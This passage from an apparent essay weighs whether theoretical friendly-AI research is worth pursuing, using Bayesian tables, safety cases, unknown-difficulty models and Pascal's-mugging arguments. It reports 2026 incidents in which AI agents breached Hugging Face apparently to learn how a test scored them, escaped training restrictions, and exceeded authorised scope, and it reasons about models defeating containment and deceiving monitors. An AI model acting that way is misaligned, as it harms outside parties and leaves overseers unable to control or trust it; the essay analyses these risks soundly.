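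That last point makes good test results hard to interpret. In the example below, the three scenarios start out equally likely, and clean tests are 80% likely in the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios but only 20% likely in the intermediate one, where faults are real but visible. The table shows how clean tests change each scenario's probability under Bayes' rule.

| Scenario | Before testing | After clean tests | After visible trouble | After visible trouble, if it is 50% likely in the pessimistic scenario |
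|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 33% | 44% | 17% | 13% |
| Intermediate | 33% | 11% | 67% | 53% |
| Pessimistic | 33% | 44% | 17% | 33% |

The percentages are invented, but they show that clean tests can raise the probability of the worst scenario as well as the best one. Visible trouble always counts against the best scenario in this example, and it also counts against the worst one if the faults there are hidden well enough.

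### The failures of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. METR reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test scored them. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

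In one way this supports Barak, since people survived a serious failure and OpenAI then changed its practices. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company stopped some training for two weeks, isolated its test systems more strongly, and monitored more of what its models did, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a possible problem. The monitoring added a modest amount, about 20%, to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

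But the victim announced the attack before OpenAI knew it was the source, and the repairs did not prevent a further incident. Press Trust of India reported that in September another agent got past its restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI paused work on its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the company now trains its leading models without live internet access because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm".

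OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that correction can work. The company had planned to release the model in October, but Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI found the fault before the public did and accepted a commercial loss. Anthropic made a similar choice when it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Both companies are acting as if they were in the intermediate scenario.

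Still, a test can reveal only the faults a model shows during it. One commenter on Barak's post wanted developers to nearly eliminate failures on current safety tests before building anything more capable, arguing that methods that fail on easy cases are unlikely to succeed on hard ones. The 2026 record falls well short of that standard.

The most worrying evidence comes from OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. They also warn that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. In the example with 20 generations, falling detection raised the chance of a missed fault from 10% to 47%. If models keep getting harder to monitor, Barak's visible failures could stop appearing while the faults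 remain.

The events of 2026 count strongly against the optimistic scenario and leave the other two open. Using the table's last column, suppose a good outcome without a theory is 95% likely in the optimistic scenario and 2% likely in the pessimistic one. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 45% if it is 60% likely in the intermediate scenario, and 24% if it is 20% likely there. So without a theory, a bad outcome is much more likely than anyone should accept, but not nearly certain. Most of the uncertainty is about whether partial methods can keep up in the intermediate scenario.

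### Safety cases

Companies that have no theory still need a way to decide whether to continue training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

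A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this model will not cause serious harm during training", and breaks it into smaller claims that can be supported by evidence such as a test result, a physical barrier or a formal proof. It covers one system in one setting and has to be revised when either changes, whereas a theory of friendly AI would explain why a whole class of systems is safe, including systems more capable than any yet built. A safety case can also be made without understanding the system, for example by arguing that it has no access to anything dangerous.

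Bu Shuqing's Chinese report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how OpenAI's version would work. The document must cover the model's alignment training, its containment and the monitoring of its behaviour, including whether the model recognises tests and acts differently in them. Another employee then writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses. Senior leaders review both documents, and any one leader can veto the training run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically.

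These are useful checks on ordinary overconfidence, although the reviewers all work for the company that wants to train the model. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, can usually assume that a larger wing will obey the same physics as a smaller one.

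Layered defences can become much weaker as a model becomes more capable. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of attempting something dangerous during training, its containment fails against 1% of attempts, and the monitors miss 2% of attempts. If the layers fail independently, the chance of an undetected escape is 1 in 100,000. But a model clever enough to defeat the containment may also be good at deceiving the monitors. If the monitors miss half of the attempts that get past the containment, the chance rises to 1 in 4,000. If the model can defeat both layers whenever it tries, the chance is 1 in 20.

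A safety case for a superintelligence would depend almost entirely on showing that the system would not try to take over. Developers could perhaps show this for a limited, compliant system without defining human good. They would still need to know that the system's good behaviour would last once it was able to take over, and no safety case so far has had to establish that.

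## Is the work worth doing if it will probably fail?

Without a complete theory of friendly AI, the risk of a bad outcome is large, so a theory would be very valuable if it arrived in time. The estimated chance that none will is 90% to 98% (Section 6). Some people have spent years on the work while expecting it to fail, though others conclude that it is pointless. In 2014 the Financial Times reported that Nate Soares saw only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI, and he later became MIRI's executive director.

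Someone can consistently expect the work to fail and still think it worth doing, because the chance of success is separate from how much extra work changes that chance. If a theory has a 5% chance whether or not one more person works on it, that person's work adds nothing. If someone can raise the chance from 1% to 1.1%, the theory will still almost certainly not arrive, but the work has added a tenth of a percentage point. A pessimist needs some way to estimate this increase, which is the marginal value of the work.

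### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out a way to estimate the value of working on one-off problems whose difficulty is unknown even to within a factor of ten. His paper for the Global Priorities Project, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, gives nuclear fusion and a concrete description of human values as examples. In his model, each problem has a fixed difficulty D. People solve it completely once they have done D units of work, and get nothing before that.

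Since nobody knows D, the model spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, up to some limit b. Every tenfold range below b is equally likely, so the problem is as likely to take between 10,000 and 100,000 researcher-years as between 100,000 and 1 million.

Suppose people have already done x units of work without success. The chance that a further amount d will be enough follows in four steps:

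1. D must lie between x and b, a stretch of length ln(b/x) on the logarithmic scale.
2. The extra work covers the part of that stretch from x to x + d, which has length ln(1 + d/x).
3. Since the probability is spread evenly, the chance of success is the second length divided by the first, or ln(1 + d/x) / ln(b/x).
4. When d is small compared with x, ln(1 + d/x) is very close to d/x, so the chance is about d / (x ln(b/x)).

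Suppose researchers have done 10,000 researcher-years of work on friendly AI, and the theory could take up to 100 million. Then b/x is 10,000, its natural logarithm is about 9.2, and another 100 researcher-years have a 100 / (10,000 × 9.2), or about 0.11%, chance of completing the theory. The table uses the exact expression from step 3 to show how this chance changes with the two uncertain inputs.

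| Work already done, in researcher-years | Most the problem could take | Chance that 100 more researcher-years solve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 million | 0.83% |
| 10,000 | 1 million | 0.22% |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 0.11% |
| 10,000 | 1 trillion | 0.05% |
| 100,000 | 100 million | 0.014% |

Raising the worst-case difficulty 10,000-fold, from 100 million to 1 trillion, only halves the value of the work. Ten times as much previous work cuts it by a factor of about seven. The value therefore depends more on how neglected the problem is than on how hard it might turn out to be. A different model, which sets no upper limit on difficulty, gives a chance of success of αd/x, where d is the additional work, x is the work already done, and α is a constant that forecasters would have to estimate from other problems. In this model too, the chance is lower when more work has already been done,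 and doubling that work halves it.

Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, noticed that this result resembles a rule of thumb some charity evaluators use, which rates a cause by its scale, neglectedness and tractability. Tractability enters only through a logarithm, so it can rarely change the answer by much more than a factor of ten. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) makes a similar claim but allows exceptions, such as problems that nobody can solve even in theory. The laws of physics might forbid teleportation, for example.

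The problem of friendly AI might have no solution. If there is a probability p that a solution exists, the value of the work is p times what it would otherwise be. Someone who is 99% sure that the problem is unsolvable should multiply the 0.11% chance by 0.01, which gives about 1 in 90,000. The value falls a hundredfold, but not to zero. Whether anyone should act on chances that small is covered in section 9.

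### Extra work before a deadline

The box model has an obvious fault when applied to friendly AI, because researchers can see that several parts of the theory are missing and that another 100 researcher-years will not supply them all. Cotton-Barratt accounts for this with a factor that measures whether success is currently within reach. The factor is close to zero for sending people to other stars, for example.

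But work done now still counts towards the total needed, even if success is not yet within reach. It usually brings the solution forward. If a field does 1,000 researcher-years of work each year and an outsider adds 100, the solution arrives about five weeks sooner. A friendly AI theory is unusual because a few weeks may make all the difference or none, depending on whether they allow the theory to be finished before the effective deadline.

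A small change to the formula allows for this. If researchers will have done R units of work by the deadline, d extra units raise the chance of finishing in time by about d / (R ln(b/x)).

| Total work by the deadline | Chance of a theory in time | What 100 more researcher-years add |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 researcher-years | 7.5% | 0.054 percentage points |
| 100,000 researcher-years | 25% | 0.011 percentage points |

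The theory is more than three times as likely to arrive in time in the second case, but extra work is worth five times as much in the first, because fewer other people contribute before the deadline. So although most of the theory's chance of arriving in time comes from the possibility that superintelligence is far off (Section 6), most of the value of extra work may not. This comparison assumes that a theory is within reach in both cases. If researchers can already tell that 20,000 researcher-years will not be enough, extra work adds nothing in the first case, and only the second is worth planning for.

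### Death with dignity

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote on LessWrong that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, and that people should instead try to help humanity "die with dignity". A MIRI colleague later explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that the post's title and closing answer were April Fool's jokes but the pessimism was sincere. Yudkowsky defined dignity mathematically, saying that a person earns it by raising the log-odds of humanity's survival.

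Odds compare the chance of success with the chance of failure, so a 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99. The log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and each extra bit doubles the odds:

log-odds = log₂(p / (1 − p)).

Raising the chance that humanity survives from 1% to 2% has the same expected value as raising it from 50% to 51%, because each adds one percentage point. Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives should therefore be indifferent between them. In log-odds, however, the first gain is more than 17 times as large. It roughly doubles the odds, which adds about one bit, while the second multiplies them by 1.04, which adds about 0.06 bits.

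The measure is useful partly because it can motivate people. *MIRI's death with dignity but in 80 seconds* considers people who lose motivation because nothing they do will make survival likely. They could change their psychology, which is hard, or persuade themselves that some plan will work after all. They could instead adopt Yudkowsky's new goal, which they can partly achieve even if humanity does not survive.

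Yudkowsky particularly wanted to discourage the second response, in which a researcher might reason that everyone is doomed unless some convenient assumption holds, and so plan as if it does. He warned that people rarely stop at one such assumption. If a researcher makes three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, the kind of world they are planning for has a probability of only 0.8%, and the plan may do harm in all the others.

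The log-odds also measure progress when success needs many separate contributions. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.1%, and ten projects would each double the odds. Together they would raise the chance to about 51%. The first project would add only 0.1 percentage points and the last nearly 17, but the last would add that much only because the other nine came before it. Each project doubles the odds, so crediting each with one bit is a fair way to share the credit. But if the other nine projects never happen, the first adds only 0.1 points.

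A commenter on the essay pointed out that the log-odds measure can recommend the wrong choice. A gamble that is equally likely to leave a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival gives a 0.55% chance overall, which is better than a certain 0.5%. But the gamble's average log-odds are those of a 0.32% chance, so someone maximising log-odds would turn it down. They might even avoid finding out how bad things are, because learning the truth spreads out the possible probabilities and so lowers the average log-odds.

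Yudkowsky replied with an analogy to betting. A bet with a 51% chance of doubling all one's money and a 49% chance of losing it has a positive expected return, but someone who takes it ten times has only about a 0.1% chance of having anything left. A gambler who expects many more bets does better to risk a fraction of the money each time. He regarded log-odds as a short-term guide for people who expect further chances to improve the odds, and absolute probability as the long-term goal. This is a good defence of the measure for someone early in a long series of projects, but it fails for someone making a single decision, as a donor choosing between two projects often is.

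Another difference between the two measures favours ordinary expected value. Suppose a pessimist sees a 90% probability that humanity's chance is only 0.1% and a 10% probability that it is 30%. A project that raises the odds by a tenth adds 0.01 percentage points in the gloomy case and about 2 points in the hopeful one. After weighting by probability, about 96% of the project's value comes from the hopeful case. The log-odds measure gives the project the same value in both cases before weighting, so 90% of its value comes from the gloomy one. A pessimist can count the hopeful case at full value without making the error Yudkowsky warned about, as long as the calculation still weights it at 10%.

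Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepts the aim of raising the log-odds but finds the language of dignity depressing. He prefers to talk about "outs", which in card games are the cards that could still win the game for a losing player. Which image works better probably depends on the person. Neither shows that work on a theory is the best way to raise the odds. MIRI (2024) announced that it now puts policy and communications ahead of technical alignment research. Section 10 covers what else a pessimist could do.

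### Wei Dai and Nesov on harmful research

All these calculations assume that extra work can only help. In 2011 and 2012 Wei Dai argued on LessWrong that research on friendly AI might do more harm than good, because anyone can use it to build an unfriendly AI.

He was thinking mainly of decision theory. AIXI, for example, might fail in practice because it reasons wrongly about its own place in the world, and he thought people trying to build practical versions of it had not noticed. A public solution would remove that obstacle. The few people around the Singularity Institute made up a large share of everyone working on decision theory for AI, so their choices could have a disproportionate effect. He had mostly stopped working on the subject himself. He considered only ethics and metaphilosophy safe to work on, and he did not think money or staff would speed up that work much.

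Wei Dai preferred to wait for either a way to make people more intelligent or whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed computer model of a particular human brain. A group ahead in emulation could give its researchers thousands of years of thinking time and would have no urgent reason to build any other kind of AI. A friendly AI is much harder to build than an unfriendly one, so its builders would need a large lead to win a direct race. In a race for emulation, careful and careless groups would face the same task, so a small lead might be enough.

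Nesov agreed that the chance of success was tiny but thought this did not matter as long as people's actions improved it. Wei Dai accepted this reasoning for humanity's overall chance of success. But he objected that Nesov counted only one route, and that slightly improving the chance of success by that route could reduce the chance by other routes by a larger amount.

Nesov replied that a world that has avoided catastrophe may still suffer one later, but a working friendly AI would make it safe for good. If disaster is nearly certain in the end, he argued, research that brings it forward by a few years does little harm in the long run, and any chance it gives of a permanent solution is a gain. He doubted that emulation would help, because careless groups would get the same extra thinking time as careful ones. He also thought that no one could set decision theory aside, because it was too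 closely tied to the question of what a machine should value.

In one of these exchanges he recalled estimating the risk that nobody would ever solve friendly AI at something like 95% if people worked on it before emulation arrived, and 97% if they did not. By those estimates, early research raised the chance of success from 3% to 5%.

Nesov meant these as final figures, with any harm already counted. To see how much harm it would take to reverse his conclusion, treat the two percentage points as the gain before harm. Suppose early research also adds h to the chance that an unfriendly AI arrives before emulation, and that humanity would otherwise have had a chance w of a good outcome once emulation arrived. The expected loss is h × w, so the research breaks even when

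h = 2 percentage points / w.

| Chance of a good outcome if emulation comes first | Extra risk of an early unfriendly AI that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|
| 5% | 40 percentage points |
| 20% | 10 percentage points |
| 50% | 4 percentage points |

Nesov and Wei Dai disagreed mainly about the chance of success after emulation. Nesov thought it was tiny, so he considered even a large increase in the early risk worth accepting. Wei Dai thought it was much higher, so for him a small increase was enough to make the research a mistake. Both were more pessimistic than the workshop report they were discussing, which gave roughly a 14% chance of a good outcome if AI came before emulation.

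Another participant objected that people predict long-term effects so badly that they should not accept a clear short-term risk for a distant benefit. He wanted research to stop until those with doubts agreed to it. The point about prediction is reasonable, but it also applies to Wei Dai's plan, since the benefit of waiting for emulation was distant and uncertain.

### Has safety research sped up AI?

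Events since 2012 count against Wei Dai's particular fear. Companies built today's leading models by training large neural networks, and none is known to have needed logical induction or a new decision theory. Logical induction is too slow to run, which limits how useful it is to any developer, careless or careful. MIRI also kept most of its later research private, although Wei Dai had warned that secrecy reduces the benefits of research and is hard to maintain.

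The case for waiting has also weakened. Wei Dai made an exception to his advice for the case where AI turned out to be much easier than emulation or enhanced intelligence, because people would then have no choice but to work on friendliness directly. That exception seems to apply now, since nobody is close to emulating a human brain, while several forecasters in section 6 expect AI systems that outperform the best human researchers by 2027.

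Practical safety research has a more mixed record. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method of training AI systems on people's comparisons of the systems' behaviour, partly so that designers would not have to write down a goal. OpenAI later used the method to make ChatGPT follow instructions, and ChatGPT's popularity drew a lot of money into AI. Developers might soon have found another way to make language models useful, so it is unclear how much time the method saved them. But the case shows that research that makes a system do what people want can also make it easier to sell.

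Suppose 1,000 people do relevant safety research, and a project adds 100 researcher-years to their total but also brings superintelligence forward by t years. The 1,000 researchers then lose 1,000 × t researcher-years of work before it arrives. The gain and the loss cancel when t is a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. Both are amounts of work, so this result does not depend on how hard the theory is, but it assumes that the project's work is as useful as everyone else's.

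A proof about idealised agents is very unlikely to bring superintelligence forward by five weeks, though a training method that makes commercial systems much more useful might easily do so. The danger of speeding up AI is therefore a reason to be careful about applied research, but a fairly weak reason to avoid the theory. That reason could become stronger if AI systems start turning abstract results into working software, because a theorem that nobody can use today may then be useful within weeks.

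### Near misses

Some people fear that the work could do something worse than speed up an ordinary disaster. An AI with values unrelated to human values would probably kill everyone, but one whose designers almost succeeded might keep people alive in terrible conditions.

Wei Dai gave a general argument that trying to build a friendly AI may be more likely than ignoring friendliness to lead to an outcome worse than extinction. Designers who aim at a friendly AI and make mistakes will end up with a similar design. The designs that produce something worse than extinction are probably also similar to a friendly AI, because only an AI whose goals involve people has a reason to keep them in existence.

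Another participant tried to make this concrete by asking what could be wrong with an almost correct design. It might omit an essential value, include a false one, or combine the right values in the wrong proportions. It might also apply the right values to the wrong things. For example, an AI that mistakenly classified certain programs as conscious might impose hardship on real people for the sake of vast numbers of simulated ones that feel nothing. The participant did not think this was really worse than extinction, but a simple programming error could be. If a program measures human welfare correctly but has a minus sign in the wrong place, it will try to minimize welfare, and a more accurate measure will make the result worse.

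Wei Dai thought designs that extract values automatically from human brains are riskier in this respect than designs with hand-written values. Someone replied that this was not obvious, and neither developed the point.

The opposing view is that near misses tend to correct themselves. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* argues that if developers can align an AI closely enough, it will want to help people and should converge on full alignment with their values. Which view is right depends on whether the mistake is one of content or of structure, a distinction Yudkowsky drew in 2001. An AI that wants to learn what is good for people will correct an error of content, such as the belief that they like being alone, when they complain. It will not do so if it also has a structural error in the part that interprets complaints. The hopeful argument therefore applies only to mistakes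 that leave the AI able to correct itself.

To weigh the two possibilities, count extinction as 0, a good outcome as +1 and a terrible near miss as −m. Work that adds g to the chance of a good outcome and n to the chance of a terrible one is worth doing only if

g > m × n.

If a disaster is ten times as bad as a good outcome is good, the work has to produce more than ten extra successes for every extra disaster. With the gain of 0.054 percentage points from the earlier example, the extra risk of disaster would have to stay below 0.0054 percentage points. Nobody has measured the ratio of extra successes to extra disasters, and people disagree widely about how bad a disaster would be relative to a success, so the calculation cannot settle whether the work is worth doing. But it shows why some people who put great weight on suffering are wary of attempts at friendly AI that seem likely to come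 close and fail.

The fear is a better reason to change the direction of the research than to stop it. Companies are already trying to give AI systems human values, by methods that nobody fully understands, so near misses are possible even if theorists stop working. A theory of how such systems fail could reduce the risk. Theorists could also concentrate on results that do not require the machine to represent human welfare, such as the proofs about shutdown in section 2. An AI designed only to obey a shutdown command would have no particular reason to keep anyone alive and suffering if it failed.

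### The value of part of a theory

The box model assigns no value to an incomplete solution. The Global Priorities Project notes that researchers can often split a problem into smaller questions, but one of these may contain nearly all the difficulty, so answering the others would help little. For a complete theory of friendly AI, that question is probably how to specify human values. Nesov's example of the 150-bit key in section 1 also assumes that partial knowledge has no use of its own.

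That assumption is doubtful for friendly AI, because developers will build powerful systems with or without a theory, and part of one might make those systems safer. Suppose a good outcome is 45% likely without a theory, one of the figures in section 7, and 90% likely with one. The 100 extra researcher-years that add 0.054 percentage points to the chance of a theory then add 0.054 × 0.45, or about 0.024 points, to the chance of a good outcome. Suppose the same work has a 5% chance of producing a partial result, such as a reliable way to stop AI agents from resisting shutdown, that raises the chance of a good outcome by one point. That adds 0.05 points, about twice the gain from the higher chance of a complete theory.

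The 5% figure is invented, but the case for theoretical research may well rest more on such by-products than on success. If so, the case would hold even if a complete theory were impossible, and theorists would have a reason to prefer topics whose results are useful on their own. By that standard, a method of predicting rare failures in large networks is a better topic than the exact weight an ideal agent should give to every possible world.

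Theorists have also identified problems before anyone could observe them. The LessWrong list in section 1 included a warning about machines that pursue their reward for its own sake, years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find out how a test scored them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues wrote about machines that resist correction in 2015, a decade before researchers could test language models for it. Later researchers knew from these warnings what to look for, but the warnings did not prevent the attack.

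A partial result can do harm if people mistake it for a complete one. A company that can prove its model will always obey a shutdown command may become less careful about risks the proof does not cover. Theorists can reduce this danger by stating their assumptions plainly, but they cannot control how a company uses the result.

### Finding out how hard the problem is

Yudkowsky said he didn't regret MIRI's work because, before anyone had tried to develop a theory of friendly AI, it might have turned out to be easy, and somebody had to make a serious attempt in case that was all it took. The box model also suggests that the early work was a good bet, even though it failed. Suppose that at the outset the theory could have taken anywhere from 100 to 100 million researcher-years, a range of six factors of ten. If a solution exists, raising the total from 100 to 10,000 had a one in three chance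 of finding it. After that failure, the next 10,000 researcher-years have only a 7.5% chance.

Failure also tells people something about whether a solution exists, but less than they might expect. Suppose someone initially thought there was a 50% chance that the problem was solvable. After 10,000 researcher-years without success, two-thirds of the solvable cases remain, so Bayes' rule gives a chance of

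(0.5 × 2/3) / (0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5) = 40%.

Another 10,000 researcher-years of failure would lower the probability that the problem is solvable only to 38%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 87 million researcher-years without success. A pessimist who is 99% sure that the problem is unsolvable therefore cannot justify that confidence by pointing to past failures. They would need something like an impossibility proof, and section 3 found none that covers the kind of theory required.

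A commenter on the Global Priorities Project's article described a case where failure is much more informative. An engineer thinks there is a 25% chance that anyone can design a bridge to meet some very strict requirements, and knows that this will fall to 10% if a set period of work produces nothing. If a design exists, the engineer therefore has a two in three chance of finding it in that period. The attempt has a 17% chance of success, and failure would give the engineer a good reason to stop. Work on friendly AI has no such clear stopping point, because the plausible range of difficulty is so wide.

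Researchers can learn more by attempting parts of the theory than by waiting to see whether a complete one appears. When Thornley proved that agents meeting six ordinary assumptions will try to control their own shutdown button, other researchers learned that they would have to give up one of the six to avoid this. Theorists can also predict what progress they should see within five years if the problem is moderately hard, and revise their estimates if they do not see it.

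Evidence of difficulty is most valuable if it changes what governments and companies do. In section 6's example, a complete theory had a 7% chance of arriving in time if superintelligence was delayed until after 2100, and a 0.2% chance if superintelligence arrived in ten years. Suppose a careful demonstration of how much of the theory is missing raised the chance of the long delay by one percentage point. That would raise the chance of having a theory in time by 0.068 percentage points, slightly more than the 0.054 points gained from 100 researcher-years of direct work when the deadline is at 20,000 researcher-years.

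Such a demonstration would have to persuade people who have strong commercial reasons to continue. A report that a small group tried and failed is easy to dismiss, since a larger or more talented group might have succeeded. Governments would have more reason to listen if several well-funded, independent teams had tried different approaches, published their results, and got stuck on the same problems. MIRI's mostly unpublished project does not meet that standard.

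## Can a very small chance of success justify the work?

By the estimates in section 8, 100 researcher-years of work on the theory would raise the chance of a good outcome by about 0.024 percentage points. One year of one researcher's work would add about 1 chance in 410,000. Few people would give up a year at those odds for an ordinary prize. But this prize might be the whole future of humanity, and some philosophers think a prize that large would justify acting on far smaller chances.

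### Astronomical stakes

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. The supercluster has about 10^13 stars, so if an average star could support 10^10 people, 10^23 people could live there at once. If computers could run human minds, he estimated that it could support about 10^38 lives a century.

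Even the lower figure is so large that it swamps very long odds. Suppose someone's work has a one in a trillion chance of making the difference between this future and extinction. Counting only a single generation of 10^23 people, the expected gain is

10^23 × 10^(−12) = 10^11 lives,

or 100 billion, about as many people as have ever lived.

Bostrom concluded that anyone who wants to maximise total well-being should care much more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is 10 million. He therefore judged that cutting the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point was worth more than settling space 10 million years sooner.

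He thought the conclusion was less clear for someone who cares only about people who are alive now or will exist anyway. For them, extinction might mainly mean the loss of about 40 years from each of six billion lives, a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. They would have more at stake if some people now alive could live long enough to enjoy the settled galaxies.

Tarsney (2023) used two simple models to test whether the far future is too unpredictable for this kind of reasoning. The case for focusing on the far future looked robust, but only for someone willing to act on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

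### Pascal's mugging

The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that believing in God is a good bet, because an infinite reward outweighs any odds against it. In 2007 Yudkowsky described a version with finite rewards, which he called Pascal's mugging. A stranger claims to have magical powers and offers to save an enormous number of lives in exchange for five dollars. Suppose the victim thinks there is a 1 in 10^30 chance that this is true. If the mugger promises to save 10^40 lives, paying him saves 10^10 lives in expectation. The mugger can make up for a lower probability by promising to save more lives.

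The natural reply is that larger promises are less believable. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky considers two ways to make this precise. One is to halve a story's probability for each extra bit in its shortest exact description, as Solomonoff's predictor does. A story that takes 332 bits then has a probability of about 10^(−100), so a promise of 10^100 lives has an expected value of about one life. But numbers can grow much faster than their descriptions. The mugger can promise 10^(10^100) lives in one short sentence, and his story would surely not take 10^100 bits to describe.

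The economist Robin Hanson suggested the other way, which is to lower the probability in proportion to the number of lives at stake, since very few people can decide the fate of so many others. A promise of N lives then has a probability of about 1/N, so its expected value stays at about one life however large N is. But under this rule, no evidence can make a large enough promise believable. If the mugger tore open the sky to prove his powers, the victim would still have to call him a liar. Physicists would have to reject a well-supported theory if it implied that humanity could have 10^(10^100) descendants.

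Yudkowsky knew of no better rule than combining the two penalties. But he did not think the puzzle affected practical decisions about humanity's future. The visible universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so the stakes are limited, and he expected people living before superintelligence to find "medium-sized opportunities" to influence what happens.

### Poorly known probabilities

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist, warned against "Pascal's scams", belief systems that ask people to hope for or fear very improbable events with huge consequences. He had people who expect superintelligence in mind. *Probability* (2013) quotes his main argument, which is that a lottery has known odds, but most small probabilities in real life are small because there is little evidence. In such cases nobody can tell a chance of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a billion, and a little more evidence could change the estimate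 enormously.

Szabo wrote that new evidence is as likely to lower an estimate of a very small chance by some factor as to raise it by the same factor. That would strengthen the case for long shots. Suppose an estimate of one in a million is equally likely to become 1 in 1,000 or one in a billion. The average of those two is about 1 in 2,000, so the estimate should already be that high. For one in a million to be right, further research would have to lower the estimate about 999 times out of 1,000. Szabo's objection therefore depends on his other claim, that imagination and bias usually make people's estimates too high.

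That claim is plausible. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* gives one reason, known as the optimizer's curse. If a donor compares 100 equally good projects and every estimate contains a random error, the project that looks best is the one with the largest error in its favor. Estimates for more speculative projects have larger errors, so those projects tend to disappoint more. The same essay points out that someone who takes a 1 in 10^21 chance seriously must also consider many other very small chances, such as the chance that delaying a stranger on the way home will lead to the conception of the wisest person in history. Work on friendly AI must also be weighed against more serious possibilities, such as the near misses described in section 8.

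In a LessWrong discussion of *Nick Szabo: Beware Pascal’s Scams*, one reader objected that Yudkowsky's organisation considered the danger from AI quite probable. A critic answered that the organisation's work also had to be likely to avert the danger, and that a donation would matter only if the organisation succeeded where everyone else would have failed. The critic was right that a particular remedy isn't likely to work just because the disaster is probable. Someone else replied that physics gives positive grounds for dismissing perpetual-motion machines, but nobody has comparable grounds for dismissing a theory of friendly AI.

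### Shrinking an estimate towards the ordinary

In 2011 Karnofsky proposed a way to correct for poor evidence. Before looking at a project's own figures, a donor should ask how much good projects of that kind usually do. This starting point is called a prior. The donor should then move from the prior towards the project's estimate, and move less if the estimate is less reliable. If both follow a bell curve, the adjusted value is

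prior + (estimate − prior) × s² / (s² + e²),

where s is how much projects usually differ and e is the typical error in the estimate. In this example, the average project does 1 unit of good per dollar and s is also 1.

| Estimated good per dollar | Typical error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.001 |

The claim that promises the most ends up with the lowest value, because the error in the estimate grows with the size of the promise. So a mugger who promised more would make his offer less attractive.

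This result depends heavily on the bell curve, which makes it almost impossible for any project to be 1,000 times as good as the average. Real projects vary much more than that. The campaign that eradicated smallpox, for example, did vastly more good per dollar than most charities. Suppose instead that projects typically differ by a factor of ten, and that the estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 100. The same formula, applied to the number of zeros, shrinks an estimate of 1 million to about 16 and an estimate of 1 trillion to about 250. The adjustment is still severe, but larger claims now count for more. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* also accepts that heavy penalties on large claims would leave some long shots worth taking.

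Karnofsky thought his method allowed for charities that work on risks to humanity's survival, but ruled out any that rely on the size of the stakes without a strong argument that their work can make a difference. Theorists of friendly AI therefore need evidence that their research helps, such as useful partial results.

### Ignoring small chances

The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton propose the simpler rule of treating any probability below some threshold as zero. The idea goes back at least to a 1714 letter by Nicolaus Bernoulli. According to a forum *Summary* of work by the philosopher Petra Kosonen, the 18th-century naturalist Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old would die on a given day, because most people ignore that risk. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 for a similar reason. Monton lets people choose their own threshold, within reason.

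The rule defeats the mugger, but it has a cost. Suppose someone who uses Buffon's threshold has to rank four ways of saving lives.

| Option | Chance of success | Lives saved if it succeeds | Expected lives | Expected lives under the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 1 in 9,999 | 1 million | 100 | 100 |
| D | 1 in 10,001 | 1 billion | 99,990 | 0 |

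This person gives up the certainty of saving a life for C, which will almost certainly fail. But they refuse to trade C for D, which is only very slightly less likely to work and would save 1,000 times as many people if it did. They even prefer A to D.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every alternative has an unattractive consequence too. They imagine a dying woman who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for 100 years at 99.9% of the previous probability, and so on. Each exchange looks favorable. After 50,000 exchanges, she has less than one chance in 10^21 of an unimaginably long life, and she dies that night.

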